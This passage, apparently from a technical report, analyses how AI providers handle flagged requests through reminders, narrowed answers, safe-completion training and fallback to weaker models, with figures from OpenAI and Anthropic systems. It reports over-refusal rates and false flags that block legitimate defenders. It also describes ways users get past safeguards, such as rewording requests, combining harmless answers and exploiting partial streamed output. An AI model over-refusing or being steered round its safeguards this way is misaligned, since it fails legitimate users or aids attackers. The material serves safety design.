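Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this idea in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They added text before and after the user's message to remind ChatGPT to respond responsibly. They had no classifier to decide when the reminder was needed, so they added it to harmless requests too.

More recent work has looked at drift, the tendency of a model to depart from its instructions as a conversation goes on. One proposed cause is that the growing amount of other text weakens the influence of the original instructions. *DIAL* (2026) tested whether a model would keep expressing a requested concept over ten turns. By the tenth turn, two methods that stated the concept only in the first turn scored 0.14 and 0.20, about the same as the 0.16 for no steering. A method that adjusted the model's internal state at every token,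 or word fragment, still scored 0.69.

Reminders slow this drift. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three small and mid-sized models play customers of a shop or an airline, and restated the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured drift as the gap between each model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal. The reminders reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%, and another model rated the answers 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, up from 2.7 to 2.9. But drift levelled off even without reminders, and for Llama 3.1 70B the estimated level at which it settles rose slightly with them, from 14.8 to 15.7.

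Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of reminder wording and timing in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD. Every four turns, judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the models had nearly stopped playing the assigned character.

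In the researchers' test, a fixed two-sentence reminder slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full character description slowed it by 35% to 38%. A short instruction, written by a separate model after it compared recent behaviour with the target, slowed it by 87%. Sending the first two only when the ratings had shifted was no better overall than sending them on a schedule. Triggered reminders come only after the drift has happened, and in this test they were no fewer than the scheduled ones.

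Each reminder applied to a single reply, and its effect faded quickly. With scheduled repeats of the full description, the symptom score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a repeat and fell by an average of 5.2 across intervals without one, although some of that fall came before the first repeat. Providers should therefore not expect a warning inserted for one turn to keep affecting the model's replies over the next ten.

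The result for tailored instructions supports using a text about the particular request rather than a general appeal to be careful. The evidence is weaker than the 87% suggests, because the model that wrote the instructions worked from the same questionnaire that the judges used to score the outcome, so the instructions may have been partly tailored to the test. Nobody in these conversations was trying to pull the model out of character either, whereas a user who wants restricted help will keep pressing the model.

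### Prompting compared with training

If written instructions are weak, a provider or operator could train the limits into the model. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared written instructions with training for assistants meant to answer only certain kinds of request. In one experiment, they limited Mistral 7B, a small model, either to language tasks such as summarising and judging sentiment, or to mathematics and running simple programs. They listed the permitted tasks in the prompt and told the model to reply to anything else with "I cannot answer that."

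They compared this with three methods used alongside the prompt. Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. Circuit breakers, a different kind of training, disrupted the model's internal processing of off-topic requests. A probe controlled whether the model could answer. In each cell below, the first figure is for the language assistant and the second is for the mathematics assistant.

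| Method | Permitted requests refused | Off-topic requests refused, kinds used in training | Off-topic requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 10%, 16% | 70%, 33% | 42%, 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1%, 0% | 95%, 99% | 28%, 52% |
| Circuit breakers | 10%, 16% | 100%, 100% | 79%, 96% |
| Probe | 19%, 4% | 100%, 100% | 91%, 93% |

The prompt alone let through most off-topic requests of new kinds. The fine-tuned language assistant refused even fewer of these than the prompted one, apparently because it had learned the examples more than the rule. Circuit breakers generalised better but were hard to tune. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning or a probe in most cases, with varied examples of what to refuse.

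These are old, small models, and larger ones did better in the same study, so the failure rates probably overstate the problem for a leading model in late 2026. But the tests used single requests with the limits stated in advance, which is easier than a long conversation. If breaches matter, an operator still needs a separate check for any topic limit that exists only in the prompt.

### When the user keeps saying no

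Repeating a message to a person raises other problems. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. A referral differs slightly from a restatement of limits, but both direct the user elsewhere and rely on the user to act.

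Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Severity made only a modest difference. The chatbots continued through an average of 4.3 refusals when the user expressed an intent to act, compared with 3.0 when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead.

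Persistence in referring users to outside help was a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of them. GPT-5.6 Luna kept referring the user through about eight refusals and asked about safety in 97% of replies. The chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which conflicts with suicide-prevention training that aims to connect the person with other people. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

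Nepal and colleagues couldn't test whether repetition persuades anyone, because the simulated user followed a script. Their results do suggest that repeating a message is an easy substitute for finding out why it didn't work the first time.

### Why a restatement binds nothing

An inserted instruction is only part of the text that shapes the model's response, and the user's messages may have more influence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, includes tests of a self-reminder on Llama 3.1 8B against nine kinds of attack. Between zero and 20% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind. Restating the limits to the user is a weaker defence still. Someone who learns that the assistant won't write ransomware can ask for a file-encryption tool instead, and the model still has every ability needed to write one.

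Reminders can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the same survey, the Llama model refused 8% of safe requests without a self-reminder and 22% with one, while harmful answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%.

If a restatement is that bad for harmless users, it may never be worth using. In the earlier example, helping with one harmful request is as bad as refusing a thousand harmless ones. Suppose a restatement prevents a tenth of the harm and is a hundredth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. It is then the best response when the chance of harm is between about 0.01% and 0.024%, a range that includes a request that one check flagged and a second check cleared. If it is instead 15% as bad as a refusal, it is never the best response, because full help is better at low risk and the example's stronger middle stage is better at higher risk. A restatement must therefore tell the model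 that the flag may be wrong and what it should still help with, so that harmless users lose little.

### When to move to a stronger stage

One clear restatement is usually enough. If a check finds that the model's answer crossed the limit anyway, repeating the restatement is unlikely to help, and the system should give a less detailed answer or block the answer. A user who rewords the same restricted request gives some evidence that the first attempt wasn't an accident. Anthropic has a rule of this kind for song lyrics and other protected text. Once Claude has declined to reproduce a work, it keeps declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation and offers to describe or analyse the work instead.

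The number of warnings depends partly on policy. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the instructions for Fable 5 had Claude give one warning before ending an abusive conversation, while those for Fable 5.1 no longer encourage it to end such conversations.

If a single lapse would do severe or irreversible damage, the system should skip restating the limits and use a control that works even if the model ignores its instructions.

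However, repetition by the user doesn't always justify a tighter restriction. Someone who asks another question about the permitted part of a topic has not raised the risk. A person in crisis who turns down a hotline is not trying to get around a limit, so the better response is to ask what makes calling difficult and keep the conversation open.

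## Narrowing the answer

Narrowing removes part of the answer, usually the part that would help someone carry out a harmful act. The user still gets an explanation or some finished work, which is all many users need. A restatement, by contrast, leaves the model able to give the whole answer.

### What to keep and what to leave out

The most common way to narrow an answer is to explain the principles and omit the procedure. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing lets its models describe well-known methods of car theft, but only in broad terms. A car owner who learns that thieves can relay the signal from a key near the front door can move the key without knowing how to build the relay.

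When a request mixes harmless and harmful tasks, the model can do the harmless ones. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter about overdue rent and a way to read the tenant's email. The model can write the letter and decline the rest, because the letter is useful by itself. This doesn't work if the harmless part exists to serve the harmful one. If someone asks for a program that steals passwords and a friendly email to send it with, the email contains nothing dangerous, but its purpose is to deliver the program to victims.

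The model can also suggest another way to reach a legitimate goal. If a user wants to get into a former colleague's account to recover a shared file, the model can explain how to ask the company's administrator for the file. Such a suggestion can accompany a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusals and steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Narrowing suits topics where the danger lies in the detail. A model can explain in general terms how viruses spread, and leaving out laboratory protocols removes most of the harm. If the danger lies in a single fact, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the model should refuse, because even the name of the town would help the pursuer.

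### The firework question

OpenAI's firework example shows how much a narrowed answer can keep. The user asked what current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance would reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, and how likely a misfire was. The refusal-trained o3 treated the question as a technical calculation and answered in full, with a list of parts. When OpenAI asked for the same information in a message beginning "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused in one sentence.

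GPT-5 received the first version and declined to give any values or calculate the misfire rate, explaining that such guidance could enable harm. For a permitted professional display, it recommended the relevant safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems. It also offered to draft questions for the supplier or to write out the circuit equations with symbols in place of numbers.

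A licensed technician or an attacker could work with this, since the data sheet supplies the missing values. The narrowed answer protects people mainly by making the attacker do more work and by sending everyone else to suppliers and licensed professionals. The drawback is that a student with a physics exercise gets much less from GPT-5 than from o3.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI attributes o3's inconsistency to its training. A model trained to judge requests responds to how harmful they sound, and learns less about what would make an answer dangerous. On dual-use subjects, the provider must then either refuse all questions about a field, such as virology, or risk giving full answers to anyone whose wording seems innocent.

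Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead. It begins with fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. To make the examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt, the written safety policy for that kind of content and an instruction to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers in full, gives high-level guidance without operational detail, or refuses with a brief reason and some alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains a new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

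The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. One grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A severe violation has a safety score of zero and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little. The helpfulness grader gives credit either for doing what the user asked or for offering clear alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal, so the model can still earn a high reward when it can't do the task. With made-up scores, the answers to a dual-use question might compare like this:

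| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation plus one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The last row has the highest score, which shows a weakness in the formula. Multiplying the scores doesn't set a hard limit, so a borderline detail can still raise the product by making the answer more helpful. In this example, training would favour the detail unless the safety grader scored the answer below 0.75. The result therefore depends on how heavily the grader penalises small violations.

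OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old version was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. The user's intent still matters, but mostly when they state a harmful aim, such as blowing up a building. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

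In the cost model, safe-completion training works mainly by reducing h, the harm that a partial answer lets through (not the helpfulness score above). It relies little on p, the chance that the request is harmful. This helps when the system has no information about the user, because if the same answer is acceptable for a technician and a bomber, the model doesn't have to determine which one is asking.

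### What OpenAI's comparisons found

OpenAI tested the method in a controlled experiment by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of the safety training.

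The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It also rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, but OpenAI averaged these ratings over safe answers only.

| Prompts | Safe completion compared with refusal training, otherwise the same model | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
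|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, more helpful by over 1 point | Safer by 10 percentage points, more helpful |

Much of the gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts could come from more informative refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. In the controlled experiment, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably mild. Some failures of this kind are to be expected, because a model that looks for a part of each request it can help with will sometimes choose the wrong part.

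OpenAI had a model rate how harmful answers were on four levels, from negligible to high, without showing it the policy. In both comparisons, a smaller share of the safe-completion models' unsafe answers fell into the top two levels. On malicious prompts, the clearest change was from high severity to low. In a separate test with 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

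The share of unsafe answers that are severe can mislead, because it falls when a model adds mild violations, even if the number of severe ones stays the same. OpenAI therefore repeated the count for the main set of prompts with all answers included, and still found a shift from severe to mild violations.

The test graders also applied much the same policy as the training graders, so the model may have learned to write answers that such graders score highly. As a partial check, OpenAI had people who had not seen the policy compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The share of answers they rated as clearly unsafe was a third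 lower for the safe-completion model than for the refusal-trained model, and half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. These ratings support the direction of the result, but few people can tell which laboratory details would help an attacker.

The helpfulness scale also gives a rough idea of when narrowing is worth using. A full answer scores 4 and a bare refusal 1, so a harmless user loses about a third as much from a partial answer that scores 3 as from a refusal. By the condition h/H + r/R < 1, that partial answer is worth using at some level of risk if it lets through less than two-thirds of the harm. An answer that offers only safety advice scores 2, so it has to let through less than a third. These fractions are approximate because the scale only ranks answers, but they show why a nearly useless answer isn't justified just because it gives some help.

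### Astra and the stricter boundary

OpenAI still trains its models this way, and the system card for Astra reports a "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. Refusals count as safe, so a model can score well by refusing too much, and OpenAI therefore measures unnecessary refusals too. It suspects that excessive refusals partly explain the improved jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family. On difficult prompts based on real traffic, and without outside safeguards, Astra was at least as safe as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

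The biology results were more mixed. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol for safety on dual-use prompts (0.970 versus 0.911) and on the most dangerous prompts (0.998 versus 0.943), but lower for not refusing harmless prompts (0.978 versus 0.989). If these scores are simple proportions, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1%.

OpenAI grades an agent's actions as well as its final message, because a careful message doesn't help if the agent has already sent the email or run the code. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests too.

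Astra can also apply a stricter boundary to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as an ability trained into the model, so OpenAI doesn't need a separate model for these users. In biology, the stricter setting makes Astra give safe completions to a wider range of dual-use prompts. In cybersecurity, it disallows most of the dual-use help that the standard policy permits, so for many requests it is closer to refusal than to narrowing.

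Ordinary safe completion gives much the same answer to everyone who asks in the same words. The stricter boundary brings p back into the decision by using what the provider knows about the account. If an account has a history of repeated requests for help linking software exploits together, the next ambiguous question from it is more likely to be harmful, so a narrower answer makes sense.

The same evidence can also fit a defender, who may work on exploits all day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company expected its launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. A security researcher whose account is wrongly placed over the threshold loses help on almost every task. OpenAI can invite such users to apply for trusted access, which replaces a guess based on behaviour with verified information.

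OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods. These limits are stricter because the same answer may do more harm to a teenager, not because the user seems malicious.

### Rewriting an answer after the model has written it

Safe completion requires control over the model's training, but an operator without that control can use software to rewrite the finished answer. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach for teenagers. Its system assigns each prompt to one of five areas, such as self-harm or substance use, and lets the model answer. If detectors classify the answer as unsafe or as a refusal, the system rewrites it under the rules for that area. For self-harm, the rules require removing methods and doses, acknowledging the user's distress and encouraging them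 to seek support.

The researchers put 513 prompts to four small and mid-sized open models, which produced 2,052 answers. About an eighth of these were unsafe or refusals, and refusals outnumbered unsafe answers by more than nine to one. The researchers compared rewriting only those answers with rewriting everything:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.2% | 11.7% |
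| Rewriting every answer | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Rewriting only unsafe answers and refusals | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Rewriting every answer did worse because it sometimes spoiled good ones. It raised the refusal rate from 17% to 25% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.4% to 6% with GPT-OSS-20B. An and colleagues suggest that cautious models resist rewriting, but GPT-OSS-20B had rarely refused before. An operator should rewrite only the answers that need it and test the rewriter with the model whose answers it will rewrite.

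Selective rewriting turned 68% of the unsafe answers and refusals into safe answers that did not refuse. The success rate was 96% for Qwen2.5 7B but only 34% for Llama. By category, it was lowest for risky and illegal behaviour, at 62%, compared with 85% for abusive language. That is discouraging for restricted topics, where risky and illegal requests matter most.

An and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which makes more sense when a teenager is looking for help than when someone is asking for a weapon. They used test prompts rather than conversations with teenagers, and relied on a general-purpose safety classifier not designed for that age group.

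### How people rate partial answers

Users seem to prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States each rated chatbot replies to eight questions, each assigned a harmless or malicious motive. The replies ranged from a bare refusal to a full answer, with three types in between: a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, and partial compliance, which gave general information without actionable details.

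Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing a malicious user. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell in between. The assigned motive made little difference overall, so a provider can't use satisfaction scores to check whether it is refusing the right people.

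Nine language models, all older than GPT-5, used partial compliance less often than other ways of declining. Six reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. Training with such a reward model may therefore push a language model towards the plain refusals that users dislike. Scoring safety and helpfulness separately, as OpenAI does, is one way to avoid this.

The study is weaker evidence for safe completion than it first appears. Nothing in its partial answers indicated that information had been left out, so people may have liked them because they didn't notice the omissions. GPT-5's reply to the firework question openly declined part of the request and offered alternatives, which makes it more like the study's redirections, and people rated those lower. The study's questions were also mild, including a request for classic jokes, and participants didn't have to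 use the answers. People may rate a vague answer lower after trying to use it for a real task.

### Judging how much detail is safe

Narrowing an answer requires judging how much detail is too much, which depends on the reader. A general hint that means nothing to a beginner may give an expert the missing idea. OpenAI's current biological safeguards mainly target novices who want to produce a known pathogen, for whom practical instructions matter most. For more capable future models, OpenAI is preparing for experts who want to create a new pathogen. It lists creative ideation among the obstacles these experts face, so even a high-level answer could give them the help they need.

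Partial answers are also hard to count. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place, and counted a reply as a refusal if a panel of models judged that it didn't answer the question in substance. By this measure, the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99%. SecureBio's earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the replies it didn't count as refusals varied considerably in risk. A partial answer can therefore be counted as a refusal or as an answer, and the total doesn't show how much information it contained.

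Specialists can make the judgement more reliable by identifying the steps where attackers in each field most often fail. A grader can then check whether an answer helps with those steps instead of relying on how detailed it seems. The provider can also check the finished answer separately, as OpenAI does with its slower detector. Neither measure stops someone from combining several harmless answers. Preventing that requires controls that apply across requests.

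A vague answer can also mislead a harmless user who takes it for a complete one, which can be dangerous in practical work. A firework crew that follows wiring instructions with one step missing is worse off than a crew that goes to the manufacturer. So the model should leave out the whole procedure rather than remove steps from the middle, and should name what it has left out. GPT-5 did both in the firework example. Naming the omission revealed little, because the user had asked for the very values it withheld.

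## Handing the request to a less capable model

Fallback passes the whole request to a less capable model, which answers as well as its ability and its own safeguards allow. Narrowing an answer requires someone to judge which details are dangerous, and fallback largely avoids that judgement.

### Why a weaker model can be safer

The case for fallback depends on uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that a person couldn't get elsewhere. If only the strongest model provides uplift, a weaker one can answer the same question at lower risk. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic sent its flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. That claim is probably too strong, because Anthropic runs safety checks on Opus 4.8 as well. In August, Anthropic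 was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which it says can't give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5.

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of cyberattack skills. But in those tests the system blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The result shows that the classifiers recognise such tasks, but not how much help an attacker could get from the weaker model.

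A weaker model also gives less help to harmless users, which limits what fallback can achieve on hard tasks. Suppose the weaker model can do 40% as much as the stronger one on a difficult virology task. An attacker then gets 40% of the harmful help, so h/H is 0.4, and a vaccine researcher loses 60% of the value, so r/R is 0.6. The sum is 1, which is no better than choosing at random between full help and refusal.

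Fallback does better than that only because many harmless users who trigger a flag ask easier questions than attackers do. If the weaker model can fully answer nine out of ten of their questions, the average r/R falls to 0.06 and the sum to 0.46. Fallback therefore works well for false alarms but poorly for real dual-use research. Anthropic doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

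### When the weaker model is still dangerous

Falling back to a less capable model fails when that model can do enough harm by itself. A convincing phishing email doesn't require a leading model, so passing the request to last year's model achieves little. Even for harder tasks, the next model down may be too close in capability to the best one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off and for the two latest Mythos models. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified.

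| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5, no safeguards | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

If harm rose in proportion to these scores, which is a crude assumption, a switch from Fable 5.2 to an unprotected Opus 5.5 would still allow 89% of the harm in the cyberattack scenarios and 97% in protein design. Anthropic doesn't switch requests on either subject to Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also has its own fallbacks, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

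OpenAI had less choice when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that requires extra safeguards, and OpenAI sent some flagged requests to GPT-5.2 instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the related GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of that level because it was not consistent enough over long operations. But it did as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in professional hacking competitions and nearly as well at exploiting flaws in web applications (87% compared with 90%). If GPT-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2-Codex, the switch would have hindered a long automated attack much more than the writing of a single exploit.

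In biology, OpenAI already treated the whole GPT-5 series as High, so GPT-5.2 would not have been a safe destination for those requests.

A provider may therefore have to keep an old model running to handle flagged requests. Anthropic regularly retires old models, and its *Claude Platform release notes* gave November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic retires Opus 4.8, it will need another model weak enough for flagged cybersecurity requests, or it will have to refuse them.

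### Anthropic's fallback in its apps

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default. When one of the classifiers, which check everything the model reads, flags a request, the category of the flag determines what happens next. In late 2026 the rules were:

| Category of flag | From a Fable model | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No |
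| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback | Yes |
| Building large language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback | Yes |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to send attempts to copy the model's abilities to Opus 4.8 as well. It now blocks requests for private reasoning outright, probably because handing them to a weaker model offers no protection when Opus's reasoning would also be valuable to a competitor training its own model.

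When a fallback exists, the app reruns the blocked request on the Opus model in the same conversation. It notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so someone who triggers a flag with a question about toxins and then asks for help with a spreadsheet will get the weaker model for the spreadsheet too.

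Switching back may not last, because the flagged passage is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps, but that is little use when the passage came from a file or web page the user still needs. Opus can also block the request, and the user then has to rephrase it or, for some professional work, apply for verified access.

Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry it on the same model or manually send it to a weaker one. This suits people who would rather reword a question than get a worse answer, while the default suits those who just want to carry on.

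### One flagged request through the API

Developers who use Anthropic's API, the interface through which their software calls the model, have to turn fallback on for each request. They can let Anthropic choose the destination or name up to three models to try in order. Suppose a company's coding assistant asks Fable 5 to test whether a known flaw in the company's own web server is exploitable, and the cybersecurity classifier flags the request before Fable writes anything. With the token counts from a sample response in Anthropic's documentation, the main fields would look like this:

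| Where | Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | `model` | `claude-fable-5` | The developer wants Fable 5 |
| Request | `fallbacks` | `"default"` | Anthropic chooses the destination |
| Response | `model` | `claude-opus-4-8` | Opus 4.8 wrote the answer |
| Response | First block of `content` | Type `fallback`, category `cyber` | The switch and its cause |
| Response | `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | The answer finished normally |
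| Response | `usage.iterations`, first entry | `message`: Fable 5, 535 tokens in, 0 out | The blocked attempt |
| Response | `usage.iterations`, second entry | `fallback_message`: Opus 4.8, 412 tokens in, 264 out | The attempt that produced the answer |

If the developer had left out `fallbacks`, the response would have been empty, with a `stop_reason` of `refusal` and the category `cyber` in the `stop_details` field. The API would still have returned a success status code, so software that checks only for errors would miss the block. If the request had fallen back while Opus 4.8 was overloaded, the developer would have received Fable's refusal and the name of a model to retry directly. A product with too small an allowance for the weaker model can therefore start refusing requests when it is busy.

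The API usually sends the user's next message to Opus 4.8 without trying Fable first. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It lasts about an hour and saves the developer from paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text, instead of the text itself.

The response to that second message has no fallback block, because no model declined it. Only the `model` field and the `fallback_message` entry show that Opus answered. A developer who counts fallback blocks will therefore underestimate how often users get the weaker model. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, so Fable may answer a later message in the same conversation.

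Agents complicate this further because an agent working on a large task may start several sub-agents, each with its own calls to the model, and the developer has to turn fallback on for every one. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), only the sub-agent that meets a block moves to the weaker model. This keeps the loss of capability small, but two models of different ability may end up writing parts of the same program.

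### When the block comes mid-answer

A classifier can also fire after the stronger model has started to answer. If the developer uses streaming, which sends the text as the model writes it, the user keeps the text that has already arrived, the API inserts a marker, and the weaker model continues from that point. The weaker model receives the visible text but not the stronger model's private reasoning or tool calls. Without streaming, the API leaves the partial answer out of the response and the weaker model starts again from the original request.

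It is safer for Opus to start the answer again than to continue Fable's. If Fable's first paragraph has already set out the difficult idea, Opus may need only ordinary ability to work out the rest. When Opus starts again without streaming, neither it nor the user sees that paragraph, but with streaming the protection depends on the classifier firing before the dangerous part appears.

The same applies to a developer who has not turned on fallback. Anthropic advises discarding any partial output. This protects harmless users from acting on half an answer, but an attacker can ignore the advice.

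### Charging for blocked requests

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. This was fair to users who triggered false alarms, but it also let attackers try different wordings for free, within the usual rate limits. On September 24, 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for such blocks in three categories: biology, language model development and the extraction of private reasoning. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose these three categories because they produce few false alarms.

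The charge is a mild deterrent. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $800. That might discourage a hobbyist, but it would hardly matter to a state weapons programme or a company trying to copy the model. If an attack needed 50,000-token prompts, the same number of attempts would cost $40,000, before any discount for repeated text.

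When a biology request falls back, the developer pays for both Fable's blocked attempt and Opus's answer, each at that model's price, even if the user is harmless. Anthropic offsets one cost of switching. A provider can store the processed text of a conversation so that later messages cost less, but a second model can't use the first one's stored copy and has to process everything again. In June, Bricken and colleagues described a credit that reduced the charge for this reprocessing from at least 1.25 times the normal input price to 0.1 times that price.

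### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

To switch requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, OpenAI used the same fast subject classifier and slower reasoning model pairing that it later used for Astra. OpenAI tuned the system to catch as much as possible and accepted many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model was right about only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the answers it flagged as restricted. It also missed 22% of the restricted prompts and 11% of the restricted answers. These figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary use, but they make the complaints that followed unsurprising.

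Some users didn't know that OpenAI had switched them to a less capable model. According to the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer noticed on February 12, 2026, that Codex had slowed down and felt different. The customer turned on its logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that false cybersecurity flags were locking people out of the model until they verified their identity. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a commenter blamed a bug that OpenAI had apparently fixed.

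A flag could also affect a user's whole account, not just the request that caused it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said affected users could regain the stronger model by joining the company's trusted-access programme. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and said it planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. Notices at first appeared only in a test version of the command-line tool, but OpenAI promised to add them to all versions of Codex.

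Vaughan (2026) reports in the blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that, by the end of April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request and rerouted everything from an account only after repeated flags. In a later post, Vaughan (2026) wrote that requests were still rerouted to GPT-5.2 in July, even for users of the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. If the destination stays the same, harmless users who are rerouted lose more capability with each new model.

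OpenAI handles its API differently. As of late 2026, its documentation says that developers get an error or temporarily lose access when its cybersecurity checks flag their traffic, with no automatic switch to another model. Developers have to decide what to do next, but they never receive an answer from a model they didn't request.

### ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations

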